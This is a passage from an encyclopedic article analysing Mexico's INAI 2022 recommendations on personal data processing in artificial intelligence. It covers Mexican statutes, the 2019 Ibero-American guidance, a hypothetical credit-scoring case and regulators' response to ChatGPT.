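# Mexico's INAI recommendations on processing personal data in artificial intelligence

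## Mexican data protection law and the Ibero-American guidance of 2019

In May 2022, Mexico's data protection authority published the non-binding *Recomendaciones para el tratamiento de datos personales derivado del uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* ("Recommendations for the processing of personal data arising from the use of artificial intelligence"). The authority, an autonomous public body, was the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI). The Recommendations explained to organisations that build or use AI how the country's data protection laws applied to that work. The obligations came from two statutes, one for private parties and one for public bodies. A network of Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese authorities had already approved two documents of AI-specific guidance at a meeting in Mexico in 2019.

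### INAI and the laws in force in 2022

Mexico added the protection of personal data to its constitution in 2009, in a new paragraph of Article 16. *El derecho de protección de datos personales en los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Mendoza Enríquez, 2021) takes this paragraph as the starting point of Mexican data protection law. The paragraph gives everyone the right to access their personal data, to have it rectified or cancelled, and to object to its use. Lawyers call these the ARCO rights, after their Spanish initials. A statute may limit them for reasons of national security, public order, public health and safety, or the rights of others.

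Congress implemented the right through two laws. The Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties (2010) covered companies and other private persons. The law for public bodies, the *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* (2017), applied to every authority of the executive, legislature and judiciary, and to autonomous bodies, political parties and public funds, at federal, state and municipal level. Trade unions and private persons who received public money stayed under the private-sector rules. Mexico replaced both laws and abolished INAI in 2025.

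INAI supervised both regimes, with counterparts in the states for state and local government. Article 89 of the 2017 law empowered it to interpret the statute, decide appeals from people whose requests a public body had refused, carry out inspections and apply coercive measures. It could also challenge legislation as unconstitutional and penalise companies that broke the private-sector law. Article 89 also allowed INAI to issue recommendations, standards and best practices. These were not binding, but following the recommendations could help a company after a security breach. Under Article 58 of the regulation that completed the private-sector law, the *Reglamento de la Ley Federal de Protección de Datos Personales* (2011, Cámara de Diputados edition), INAI could consider whether the company had followed them when deciding how far to reduce the penalty.

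Both laws placed most of their duties on the controller, the person or body that decides how and why to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, and the data subject is the person the data are about. Eight principles governed what a controller could do, and the 2011 regulation defined each for the private sector in terms close to those of the public-sector law. Lawfulness required the controller to follow Mexican and international law when handling data. Consent required it to obtain the data subject's agreement for named purposes, unless the statute made an exception. Information required it to tell people about the existence and main features of the processing in a privacy notice. Quality required data to be accurate, complete, relevant, correct and up to date for their purpose. Purpose limited the controller to the uses set out in the privacy notice.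 Fairness (*lealtad*) required it to put the data subject's interests and reasonable expectation of privacy first, and prohibited deceit. Proportionality limited it to data that were necessary, adequate and relevant. Accountability made it answerable for all data in its custody, including data it had passed to a processor in Mexico or abroad.

Two duties accompanied the principles. The duty of security requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards against loss, alteration and unauthorised use. The duty of confidentiality binds everyone who handles the data at any stage, and under the 2017 law it continued after their relationship with the controller ended.

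As a general rule, a controller had tacit consent if a person had been able to read the privacy notice and did not object. Express consent was necessary for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, beliefs or sexual preference, and in the private sector also for financial data. For anyone collecting data from the web to train a model, the relevant provisions were those on publicly accessible sources, which included web pages open to general consultation. A public body needed no consent for data from these sources, provided the information had no unlawful origin. The private-sector regulation had the same category, but required companies to respect the person's reasonable expectation of privacy even when they used such sources.

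### Where the public and private rules differed

The two regimes differed widely on impact assessments. An impact assessment is a documented analysis, made before processing starts, of the risks to data subjects and the measures against them. Article 74 of the 2017 law required one from any public body that planned to launch or modify a policy, computer system, application or other technology involving "intensive or relevant" processing of personal data. Article 75 set three conditions for such processing: inherent risks to the data, the presence of sensitive data, and actual or planned transfers to third parties. The article joins these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading the duty did not cover a risky system that used no sensitive data or involved no such transfers. The Sistema Nacional de Transparencia, which coordinated INAI with its state counterparts, could add criteria,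 such as the number of people affected or the technology used. Its council took up rules on the assessments on 15 December 2017.

A public body had to file the assessment thirty working days before launch. INAI or the state authority then had thirty working days to respond with non-binding recommendations, so the reply could arrive just as the system went live. Article 79 also let a public body skip the assessment in an emergency or if it judged that an assessment could compromise the project's intended effect. This second exception was generous because it relied on the judgment of the body that wanted the system.

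Private companies had no such duty. The closest provision was Article 48 of the 2011 regulation, which listed measures a controller could adopt to show accountability, including a procedure for dealing with the privacy risks of new products, services, technologies and business models.

The rules on automated decisions also differed, though less obviously. Article 47 of the 2017 law gave people a right to object to automated processing by a public body, or to demand that it stop, if the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects without human intervention and either had unwanted legal effects or significantly affected their interests, rights or freedoms. The article named work performance, economic situation, health, sexual preferences, reliability and behaviour. People had to give reasons for objecting, and could appeal to INAI or the state authority if the public body refused.

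A company's customers had no specific right to object to automated processing, only a general right to object, which required a legitimate cause arising from their own situation. However, Article 112 of the 2011 regulation required a company to tell people when it made decisions without human assessment. They could then ask which data it had used, correct any errors, and on that basis request reconsideration through whatever mechanism the company had in place. Someone whom a bank's scoring program had turned down on the basis of accurate data was therefore in a weak position. The private-sector rules were more explicit about notice than the public-sector ones, though, since the 2017 law's list of what a public body had to put in its privacy notice did not include automated decisions.

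The 2017 law also set two rules that did not apply to the private sector. People could obtain their data from a public body in a structured, commonly used electronic format (data portability), and public bodies had to design their systems to comply with the law and make compliance the default.

Mendoza Enríquez, writing before the Recommendations appeared, argued that the main problem with AI was the lack of means to exercise the rights, rather than missing rules. A person whose face a state recognition system has matched can hardly access or correct the data before the harm occurs, and may not know that the system holds them. Mexican law also relied heavily on the privacy notice, which in Mendoza Enríquez's view ensures neither real understanding nor ethical use. The users whom the consultancy Cambridge Analytica profiled for political advertising had consented, because an app made consent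 a condition of use. The gaps between the two Mexican regimes suggest that missing rules were also a problem, at least for companies' customers, who lacked some of the rights altogether.

### The road to Naucalpan

The regional guidance grew out of an earlier effort to make the data protection laws of Latin America, Spain and Portugal more alike. The Spanish authority and delegations from 14 countries founded the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, or Ibero-American Network, in Guatemala in 2003, according to Muñoz del Arco's history, *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*. In October 2016 the region's heads of state and government, meeting in Colombia, asked the network for a proposal on effective cooperation in data protection.

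INAI held the network's presidency at the time and led the drafting. It presented a text to the members in Montevideo on 8 and 9 November 2016, and they had all of December to comment. The draft was debated at a workshop in Cartagena, Colombia, in May 2017, according to the drafting history in the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos' *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales* (2024). The network approved the final version, the *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), in Santiago, Chile, on 20 June 2017.

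These standards are a model for legislators and have no legal force of their own in any country. Muñoz del Arco names the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe's Convention 108 as their sources. The standards also clearly resemble Mexico's public-sector law, which Congress had passed only months earlier. Their article on automated decisions lists the same personal aspects, from work performance to behaviour, in almost the same words. The network approved an updated version, the *Estándares de Protección de Datos para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), in Cartagena on 26 May 2026.

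The world's privacy authorities began to discuss AI and robotics at their annual conference in Marrakech in 2016, and in Brussels in 2018 they adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, with six guiding principles. On 21 June 2019, at its meeting in Naucalpan de Juárez, just outside Mexico City, the Ibero-American Network approved a set of general recommendations on AI and a longer set of specific guidelines, the *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019). The network had consulted the public on the guidelines and considered the comments in the final draft.

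The general recommendations are ten, as summarised on the legal news site JD Supra:

1. Comply with local data protection law.
2. Carry out an impact assessment.
3. Build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default.
4. Put accountability into practice.
5. Set up suitable governance within the organisation developing the AI.
6. Take measures to uphold the data protection principles.
7. Respect data subjects' rights and provide working means to exercise them.
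8. Ensure the quality of the data.
9. Use anonymisation tools.
10. Increase trust and transparency.

Guidance that general leaves little to disagree with. The authorities took firmer positions in the specific guidelines, which go through the 2017 standards principle by principle, restating each and adding a list of measures for AI projects.

### Legal bases, consent and purpose

Before a controller feeds personal data into an AI system, it needs a legal basis, a ground that permits the processing. The standards recognise nine:

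- the data subject's consent for one or more specific purposes;
- a court order, or a reasoned order from a competent public authority;
- the exercise of a public authority's own powers, or an authorisation in law;
- the recognition or defence of the data subject's rights before a public authority;
- a contract, or steps towards one, to which the data subject is a party;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
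- the vital interests of the data subject or another person;
- reasons of public interest laid down in law;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights outweigh them, particularly where the data subject is a child.

Public authorities may not rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their functions. For companies, legitimate interest is the most flexible ground on the list. But Mexican law made consent the rule, and neither statute included legitimate interest in its closed set of exceptions. A Mexican company that followed the regional list could therefore have lacked a lawful basis under Mexican law. The guidelines allow for such differences, since the network described the standards as something for states to adopt and develop in their own legislation.

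When a controller relies on consent, the Ibero-American Network advised that the system include a simple, free way to give or refuse it, built in during development or, at the latest, before use. The request has to name concrete purposes, so a blanket agreement to "processing" is not enough. An incompatible new purpose requires new consent. The controller should keep a record of who agreed and who refused.

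The authorities advised that the stated purposes for processing personal data should explicitly include use in AI. Otherwise, a company might use an old customer database for AI without having told its customers. If the data came from another organisation, the recipient should check that the original collector had told people about that use. The authorities also urged particular care with models that keep learning from new data once in operation, because it is harder to tell people in advance what such a model will use their data for.

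### Transparency and the logic of the model

Controllers should tell people expressly that they use automated processes, and tell them when they are dealing with an AI system. A company should not mislead anyone about whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The authorities also suggested, as good practice, keeping people informed about how automated decisions may affect them and how they can ask for a human to intervene.

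The harder question was how much to reveal about the model itself, since a full account of an algorithm may expose trade secrets and still mean nothing to most readers. The network decided that controllers should explain in plain language how the system works in outline and how it weighs and correlates the data. They do not have to publish the algorithm or explain it completely. The authorities added that providing this information should not harm the user's experience, which is an odd condition to place on a right to information. They proposed videos, cartoons and standard icons to make the explanation easier to understand.

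The guidelines recommend giving more information to a person who makes an access request. This includes explaining, where possible, which variables the algorithm uses and how much weight each carries, describing the input data and expected output, and letting the person check their own profile and the sources behind it. This is feasible for a simple credit-scoring formula. But a list of variables and weights would explain very little about a large neural network with millions of parameters or more, and the guidelines qualify the advice with "where possible" without offering an alternative.

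### Using less data

The principle of proportionality is hard to reconcile with machine learning, because developers often gain accuracy by adding data. The authorities conceded that it is difficult to determine in advance exactly what information an algorithm will need, so they called for proportionality to be assessed repeatedly. Developers should consider the intended area of use when they select data, assess the data's quality, nature, origin and amount, and remove redundant or marginal data during development and training. They should then monitor the model's accuracy as new data come in. According to the guidelines, developers also benefit from complying, because irrelevant personal information can lead an algorithm to coincidental correlations.

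The authorities preferred that systems work without personal data where possible. Otherwise they recommended encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes. They also mentioned synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns of real ones, as a possible way to use less personal data. They gave this suggestion a single sentence and did not mention that developers commonly generate synthetic data from real personal data, so processing the real data still needs a legal basis.

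### Human intervention

The 2019 guidance went well beyond Mexican law on automated decisions. Under the standards, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate or predict personal aspects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the controller, domestic law authorises it, or the person has demonstrably consented. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, receive an explanation, express their point of view and contest the decision. The standards do not guarantee these safeguards when domestic law authorises the decision. They always prohibit automated processing that discriminates on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, health or sexual orientation.

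Article 112 of Mexico's private-sector regulation let customers have the input data corrected and then ask the company to reconsider its decision. The regional text went much further by letting customers dispute the decision itself, even if every input was accurate.

To make these rights work in practice, the guidelines advise developers to program systems so that the controller can carry out requests for access, correction or deletion. They also suggest a privacy dashboard where people can manage their own data. Many AI projects involve outside suppliers, and it can be unclear which party is responsible, so contracts should specify what the supplier may do with the data. If an analytics firm has enough freedom and expertise to decide which data to obtain and how to apply its own techniques, it becomes a controller itself, with a controller's obligations.

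### Privacy by design and impact assessments

Privacy by design means building data protection into a system from the design stage. The network asked developers to treat privacy as a requirement of the system's architecture, to find technical remedies for privacy risks before they materialise, and to consider whether a less invasive method could achieve the same goal. Privacy by default means that the system processes as little personal data as possible and keeps it from being accessible to an indefinite number of people, without the user having to change any settings. Mexican public bodies already had a legal duty of this kind, but it was new for companies.

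The most demanding advice concerns impact assessments. The 2017 standards require one only where processing is likely to carry a high risk to data subjects. For AI, the guidelines recommend one whenever any of these circumstances applies:

- the project processes personal data;
- people could perceive the type of AI as particularly intrusive;
- the system's results could lead to actions or decisions that affect data subjects.

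Any project that processes personal data meets the test, so the other two conditions add little within data protection law, and the standards' high-risk threshold no longer applies. Both a shop's recommendation engine and a police face-recognition system would need an assessment. The assessment should examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, including those from analysing sensitive data, and evaluate the measures against them. The controller should check periodically that the measures work and keep the documents ready for an inspection or dispute. Mexican public bodies had to do something similar in the narrower circumstances of Article 75, but for Mexican companies in 2019 all of this was voluntary.

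## What the 2022 recommendations ask of organisations that use AI

In its Recommendations of May 2022, INAI took the principles and duties from the two Mexican statutes and the definition of AI from the Ibero-American Network's guidance. It added a checklist that organisations could use to examine their own projects. The fullest published description, by the Mexico City lawyer Guzmán Rodríguez in *Mexico*, outlines every section and gives five sample questions from the checklist. Two law firms and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published shorter descriptions. None of the four descriptions reproduces the table of measures or the whole checklist, so they only summarise most of INAI's advice.

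INAI addressed the recommendations to public and private organisations that develop or use AI products or services. The OECD's *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists three aims: to spread knowledge of how AI relates to the right to data protection, to promote the appropriate and ethical use of personal information, and to help organisations meet their duty of security.

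The recommendations created no new legal obligations, but following them could help a company after a security breach.

The Recommendations have eight sections:

1. Glossary
2. Introduction
3. What AI is
4. Types of AI
5. Principles for AI
6. Uses of AI in new technologies
7. The relationship between AI and data protection
8. Data protection points to consider when developing and implementing AI products or services

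The first six are mostly explanatory. An organisation that wants to know what to do would turn to the seventh for the table of measures and the eighth for the checklist.

### Definition, types and principles

INAI acknowledged that AI has no generally accepted definition and adopted the one from the network's general recommendations of 2019. It treats AI as an "umbrella concept" for computational techniques, from algorithmic models to machine learning and deep learning, that make machines better at performing activities. INAI added that these techniques need a great deal of information to work properly, which may include personal data.

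The definition is broad enough to cover a bank's old scoring formula as well as a large neural network. This breadth made little practical difference, because Mexican data protection law covered any processing of personal data, whatever the technique. In a statute that applied only to AI, the same definition would bring in a lot of ordinary software.

INAI listed four types of AI, following the researcher Arend Hintze. Reactive machines decide based only on the present and cannot learn from experience, like a chess program that considers only the current board. Machines with limited memory use stored experience and rules to make decisions. Machines with a theory of mind would interpret people's thoughts and emotions, and self-aware machines would also form a picture of themselves and their own behaviour.

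This classification is of little use for data protection. The last two types were hypothetical when INAI wrote the recommendations, and the difference between the first two has little to do with the risk to people. A system that keeps no record of past cases can still lead the police to the wrong person. Guzmán Rodríguez mentions no measure that applies to only some of the types.

INAI also adopted the OECD's five principles for AI, which have more legal relevance. Under these principles, AI should contribute to people's well-being and to inclusive, sustainable growth. It should respect human values and treat people fairly. Its workings should be explainable, and it should be robust and safe. The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for how it functions.

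Guzmán Rodríguez considers transparency, security and accountability the OECD principles closest to data protection. Under the transparency principle, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and those affected by its output should be able to understand that output. Anyone harmed by the output should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The security principle calls for risk management at every phase of a system's life and for records for tracing its datasets, processes and decisions.

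The right to challenge an output went further than Mexico's private-sector rules, which let a customer correct the data and then ask for reconsideration. INAI could recommend the OECD's standard to companies, but had no statutory power to enforce it.

### From policing to robots

The section on new technologies covers nine topics:

- public safety and law enforcement;
- education;
- e-government;
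- privacy by design as a best practice;
- the protection of personal information in large-scale data analysis;
- virtual and augmented reality;
- AI and cloud computing;
- the combination of cloud computing, AI and data protection;
- robotic devices in the public and private sectors.

These overviews of cases and considerations lead up to the checklist. *Challenges* (2023), an article by the law firm ECIJA, adds that INAI emphasised how AI systems use personal data to build profiles, locate people, detect faces and process audio.

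An organisation still had to work out which statute governed its use of AI. A state university that installed face recognition at its gates came under the public-sector law and might have to file an impact assessment before launch, while a private university that bought the same product had no duty to file one.

Mexican law was already fairly specific about cloud computing. Article 52 of the 2011 regulation let companies use a cloud service under the provider's standard terms, as most customers of large AI services do, only if the provider met certain conditions. For example, the provider could not claim ownership of the data and had to guarantee that it would delete them once the service ended.

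### The table of measures

INAI's table explains each of the eight principles and the two duties, and lists measures for complying with them. Guzmán Rodríguez found that these measures did not differ much from those for any other kind of data processing, which is unsurprising because the principles contained no exception for AI.

The questions on **lawfulness** in INAI's checklist are whether the organisation knows the rules that govern its processing and whether it has the legal powers to carry it out. The question about powers matters most to public bodies, which may act only where a law authorises them. A tax office that lawfully holds a database of taxpayers, for example, does not automatically have the power to predict which of them will commit fraud. For a company, the more useful question is whether it has consent or can rely on an exception.

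The Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos had given similar but more detailed advice in 2019. It told controllers to check the rules on health, finance and banking as well as data protection law, and suggested that they also consult case law and non-binding human rights instruments. It also wanted contracts with third parties to include an obligation to comply.

**Consent** had to cover the specific purposes in the privacy notice. Mexican law often accepted silence as consent, but not for sensitive data, and AI makes it harder to tell which data are sensitive. As the network had warned, linking different kinds of personal data can reveal confidential information about someone. For example, a pharmacy chain might have tacit consent to record ordinary purchases, then use those records to train a model that infers which customers are pregnant. Because that inference concerns health, even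 though no single purchase does, a cautious company would obtain express consent before making it.

On **purpose limitation**, *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data* (2022), a client note by another law firm, Basham, reports a recommendation that the privacy notice include every purpose for which the AI product or service processes personal data. An organisation therefore has to compare its notice with its plans before it trains anything. The network had gone slightly further, asking that the purposes explicitly mention use in AI. A notice that says "to assess credit applications" would satisfy the recommendation as Basham summarises it, but a customer reading it might assume that a bank employee assesses the applications.

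Mexican law dealt with **transparency** through the principle of information, and its main instrument was again the privacy notice. People can learn from a list of purposes what an organisation wants their data for, but not how a model arrives at a result, which is what the OECD's principle is about. The private-sector regulation partly addressed this by requiring companies to disclose decisions they made without human assessment.

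For **proportionality**, INAI advised that the AI should process only data that are necessary, adequate and relevant to the purpose. In the checklist, it asks whether the organisation is certain of this. Such certainty is difficult before training because, as the network had conceded in 2019, developers often do not yet know which variables will improve a model. A developer might have to answer no at first, then test the model on a small sample and remove the variables that contribute nothing.

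Under the principle of **quality**, INAI asked about periodic reviews of the algorithms. The published descriptions give no specific measures for the principles of **fairness** or **accountability**. The risk analysis, which also appears in the checklist, fits naturally under the duty of **security**. **Confidentiality** mattered wherever developers, contractors or a model's users could see personal data.

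### Privacy by design, risk analysis and impact assessments

INAI presented privacy by design as a best practice in developing AI products and services. It was optional for companies, but the 2017 law required it of ministries.

Another item on the checklist is whether anyone has carried out a risk analysis of the personal data that the AI product or service processes. This analysis identifies threats to the data, such as theft, loss or unauthorised access, and estimates how serious they are. Both Mexican regimes already included it among their security measures.

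An impact assessment also covers how the processing will affect people when everything works as planned. A welfare office might protect its database perfectly and still use it to cut off benefits to the wrong families, a harm that a risk analysis limited to security would not cover.

None of the published descriptions mentions advice on impact assessments, which the network had recommended for every AI project that processes personal data. These assessments remained voluntary for companies, whatever INAI wrote about them.

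### The checklist and the good practices

Guzmán Rodríguez considers the checklist the most relevant part of the document. It is extensive, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The five sample questions are, in paraphrase:

- Do you know the rules on the processing of personal data by the AI product or service you develop or use?
- Do you have the legal powers to carry out this processing?
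- Are you certain that the data are necessary, adequate and relevant to the purposes for which they were collected?
- Do you periodically review the algorithms to make sure that they use accurate, complete and up-to-date data for decisions?
- Have you carried out a risk analysis of the personal data?

The yes-or-no format suits a small company or a municipal office without a data protection lawyer because it turns abstract principles into tasks. Its weakness is that a "yes" doesn't include the reasons behind it. Two companies can both report a risk analysis even if one spent a month on it and the other an afternoon. The format also doesn't allow "partly" or "not yet", which would be the accurate answer for many projects still in development.

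Basham also mentions a separate checklist of best practices but doesn't list its contents. Keeping it apart from the compliance checklist makes sense, because it distinguishes possible breaches of the law from what may only be room for improvement. The OECD's entry, last updated in February 2024, records no evaluation of the Recommendations.

### An illustration: the lender and its call records

A hypothetical case shows how the checklist and the measures would work in practice. A private lender wants to train a credit-scoring model on its customer-service records (call transcripts, emails and complaints). In its privacy notice, the lender says it keeps these records to answer enquiries and resolve problems.

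The lender can easily answer the question about which rules apply. It will probably tick "not applicable" for the question about legal powers, since it is not a public authority. That answer is defensible, but risky if the lender takes it to mean that it needs no legal ground.

The project fails on purpose limitation because the notice does not mention credit scoring, and so does not cover every purpose for which the model will use the data. The private-sector law required new consent only for a purpose that was not compatible with or analogous to the original one, but credit scoring is hard to defend on that basis, because someone who phones about a wrong charge does not expect the call to affect a later loan application. The law also made an exception for processing that fulfils obligations arising from a legal relationship with the customer, but the lender has no obligation to its existing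 customers to train a model.

Rivera Vélez (2025), a Mexican journal article in *Desafíos normativos en la era digital*, reaches the same result using a stricter rule. Rivera Vélez argues that developers should not use people's data without their explicit consent to its use in developing AI, because this would violate the purpose principle. This is too strict as a general account of Mexican law, since tacit consent was often sufficient. The difference hardly matters for this lender because the transcripts contain financial data, which required express consent in the private sector.

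The lender could therefore issue a new notice and ask its customers to agree. Many will not reply, and it would have to leave their records out. The customers who agree may differ from the others, for example by being younger or more satisfied with the service, and a model trained on their records could be inaccurate for everyone else.

The private-sector law also did not require consent for data that had first been dissociated, meaning stripped of everything that could identify the person. This is fairly easy with a table of payment dates. It is harder with a transcript, where a customer may mention an employer, a street and a sick daughter, and someone could still recognise the family after the name was deleted.

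Even if the lender obtains consent, it still has to ask whether the data are necessary, adequate and relevant, and the answer changes the project. Missed payments are clearly relevant to credit, but an angry tone is much less so, and a model that learned to mark down people who complain would be hard to reconcile with fairness. Remarks about illness are sensitive data and would need express written consent. The sensible course is to discard the free text, keep a few facts, such as a request to postpone a payment, and then test whether even these improve the predictions over repayment history alone.

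The review question requires another change to the plan. A customer who reported losing a job three years ago may have found another within a month without telling the lender. The record was accurate on the day of the call but would now give the model wrong information. The lender needs a cut-off date for old records and a way to correct them, and until it has both, its answer to the question is "no". The risk analysis is easier, but it should cover both the original database and the copies of transcripts that developers make during training.

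The lender could answer "yes" to all five questions and still not know how much extra accuracy justifies using more personal data, whether the model treats speakers of Indigenous languages worse because their calls are shorter, or what a rejected applicant can demand.

It would also remain unclear what should happen to the finished model when a customer withdraws consent. Rivera Vélez proposes a six-step test that ends with checking whether the organisation can delete or anonymise the information once processing ends. The lender can delete the transcripts, but the model's parameters will still reflect them. One form of anonymisation Rivera Vélez mentions is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person. The lender would have to build this in before training, since it cannot add it to a finished model.

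### Comparison with the 2019 guidance

INAI took some of its checklist, as well as the definition, from the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos. In the clearest case, the network had advised controllers to review algorithms periodically so that the data used for decisions stay accurate, complete and up to date, and INAI turned this into a question with almost the same wording. Neither version clearly separates reviewing an algorithm from reviewing its data. A sound algorithm can process outdated data, so the lender would have to check its records as well as its model. INAI's questions about applicable rules and legal powers also closely match the network's measures for lawfulness.

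INAI's main addition was the checklist format. The network had published long lists of measures, and controllers had to turn these into procedures themselves. INAI also explained more of the technology. Its glossary covers chatbots, data mining and the internet of things, while the glossary in the network's specific guidelines has only four entries, all abbreviations or short names.

INAI's other addition was to link the advice to Mexican statutes. The network had to write for many legal systems, and often qualified its advice by referring to national law. INAI could tell organisations which principles bound them. Companies that followed its text were therefore less likely to rely by mistake on legitimate interest, which the network listed as a legal basis but Mexican law did not recognise.

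The same connection made the guidance weaker on automated decisions. The network had recommended human intervention, an explanation and a way to contest the decision. INAI discussed the growing use of automated decisions in its introduction and referred to the European Union's rules on profiling. The published descriptions include no measure on human intervention, but they are too selective to show that INAI left it out. Even if INAI repeated the network's advice in full, a customer rejected by the lender's model could not have enforced it, because the private-sector law contained no such rights.

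The network's guidelines would also have required the lender to do more about discrimination. They call for constant monitoring of a model for bias, with reports and statistics that the controller can analyse. They advise keeping records of how developers selected the data, built the algorithm and tested it before use. With these records, the lender could find out whether its model was rejecting people because of the language they spoke on the phone.

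## Generative AI and the reception of the recommendations, 2022 to early 2025

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, six months after INAI published the Recommendations. ChatGPT runs on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. It raised data protection problems because people typed personal details into it and because OpenAI had trained the model on large amounts of web text, including information about people who had never used the service.

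### The coordinated action on ChatGPT

On 8 May 2023 the Ibero-American Network announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. DataGuidance's *International* (2023), a news item on a legal research platform, gives the network's concerns:

- the legal bases for the processing, and what OpenAI told people about it;
- whether people could exercise their data protection rights;
- possible transfers of personal data to third parties without consent;
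- the lack of age controls to keep minors out;
- uncertainty about whether OpenAI had adequate security measures.

Most of this is ordinary data protection law, which already bound Mexican companies whatever software they used. Only age control had no direct counterpart among the eight principles and two duties. OlarteMoure's *ChatGPT under inspection* (2023), a note by a Colombian law firm, also mentions the purposes of the processing, another of the eight principles.

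The network's 16 authorities proposed to "initiate supervision" of ChatGPT and to coordinate their work for the first time, according to *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the meantime, the network advised users to read ChatGPT's privacy policy before giving it personal data. This advice was sensible but did not help people whose information was already in the training text, because they might never have used ChatGPT.

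Within a week, Colombia's authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (2023), opened an investigation on its own initiative as part of the network's action, which it announced on 15 May in *Superindustria le pone la lupa a la aplicación "Chat-GPT"*. The investigation was to establish whether OpenAI complied with Colombia's 2012 data protection law, including the principle that a company must be able to demonstrate its compliance. The authority also gave users fuller advice, telling them to consider whether to provide personal data at all and to treat the chatbot's answers with caution.

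INAI's part is much less clear. It belonged to the network, but neither DataGuidance nor IAPP names it or mentions a separate Mexican investigation. INAI was also poorly placed to open one, because its plenary, the board of commissioners that took its decisions, had too few members to meet. On 30 March 2023 the plenary had adopted temporary measures for the period when it could not sit. According to INAI (2023), nearly 7,000 challenges awaited a decision. The Supreme Court later suspended the quorum rule, and Ibero, a university in Mexico City, told its staff that the plenary could again sit validly with four members. The paralysis may explain why INAI was less visible than its Colombian counterpart, although the published accounts of the action do not make that connection.

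The joint action has no known outcome. In slides from 2023, Muñoz del Arco described it as the network's first cooperation on legal compliance and still in progress. The network planned to discuss the monitoring of ChatGPT at its twentieth-anniversary meeting in Guatemala that September. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, contains only the announcement of 8 May and lists the status as "under deliberation". Neither source mentions a finding, an order or a penalty.

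### What INAI's commissioners and staff said

INAI's president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena, warned at a Senate forum that AI could widen inequality. The news site Vocero covered the forum on 3 August 2023. Senator Alejandra Lagunes had opened it on behalf of the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, a group of legislators, officials, companies and academics. Ibarra Cadena argued that Mexico needed a specialised body such as INAI to protect personal data and promote the transparency of private-sector algorithms. As evidence of INAI's work, she cited projects with UNESCO that covered algorithmic transparency and notable cases of AI in the public sector. She also asked the senators to restore the quorum of INAI's plenary.

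Her ambition for private-sector algorithms went beyond INAI's powers, since companies had to disclose automated decisions but not how their models worked. UNESCO's *México* (2024), an assessment of the country's readiness for AI, notes that the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada also restricts how far governments can demand disclosure of proprietary algorithms and source code. INAI could encourage companies to explain their systems, but even a new Mexican law would have had to comply with the agreement.

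*Regulatory Strategies and Priorities of Data Protection Authorities in Latin America* (Badillo and Imran, 2024), a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that INAI commissioners also said several times at public events that digitalisation and AI made it necessary to update the law. The survey does not name the commissioners. Published accounts of this period contain no comparable dated statement by Ibarra Cadena's colleagues Adrián Alcalá Méndez, Josefina Román Vergara and Norma Julieta del Río Venegas. Alcalá Méndez succeeded Ibarra Cadena as president by two votes to one, Vocero reported, for a term meant to last until 2026.

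Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández, INAI's director of regulation and consultation, was more specific about what should change. Vocero reported that he called reform of the private-sector law indispensable when Lagunes presented the conclusions of six working groups on AI. He was reporting on a working group, and his view does not show that the plenary had adopted a position on the content of a new law.

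Badillo and Imran found that INAI never proposed a specific reform of its own. In its institutional plan, it offered technical support and advice while others updated the private-sector law. Argentina's authority had gone further by drafting a bill after a public consultation, and the executive sent it to Congress in June 2023. The survey also lists the authorities that were working on AI guidance or planning more of it in 2024, including Argentina's, Brazil's and the Ibero-American Network, but not INAI. INAI had less need of a first document because it had already published the Recommendations, though it had written them before most people had used a generative model.

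INAI was involved in one broader text, an October 2023 agreement issued by the Sistema Nacional de Transparencia, which it coordinated. Ibero cites the agreement alongside a list of digital rights that includes rights to human-centred AI, to privacy and data protection in the use of AI, and to transparency about that use. Neither of the two data protection statutes contained rights specific to AI.

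### How lawyers received the document

The first reactions were favourable. In June 2022, within weeks of publication, the law firm Basham told clients that the Recommendations were relevant and "of great utility". But a client note is not a rigorous review, and the advice was too new for anyone to have tested it on a real project.

Guzmán Rodríguez was more measured. Neither data protection law had changed since its enactment, and he said people welcomed the Recommendations because they made clear that the existing provisions also covered new kinds of processing. He called INAI's treatment of AI "basic and general" and noted that it did not try to offer new concepts. This was only partly a criticism, since he also described the document as a simple explanation meant for individuals, companies and agencies of every kind. A small business that had never thought of its chatbot as data processing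 could learn something from it, though a company with its own privacy lawyers would have found little that was new to them.

By October 2023, with generative AI in wide use, the firm ECIJA considered INAI's contribution valuable but argued that Mexico still needed legislation on specific and informed consent, responsibility for breaches, discrimination, and easier ways for people to exercise their rights. Its underlying complaint was that Mexican legislation did not clearly define how organisations could process personal data when using AI.

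### Gaps in the law, or principles that already applied?

The main objection to the Recommendations, raised in ECIJA's article, is that non-binding guidance cannot supply rules that Congress has not passed. The natural reply is that the principles were already binding and INAI only had to explain them. Each argument is right for some of the four topics in ECIJA's article.

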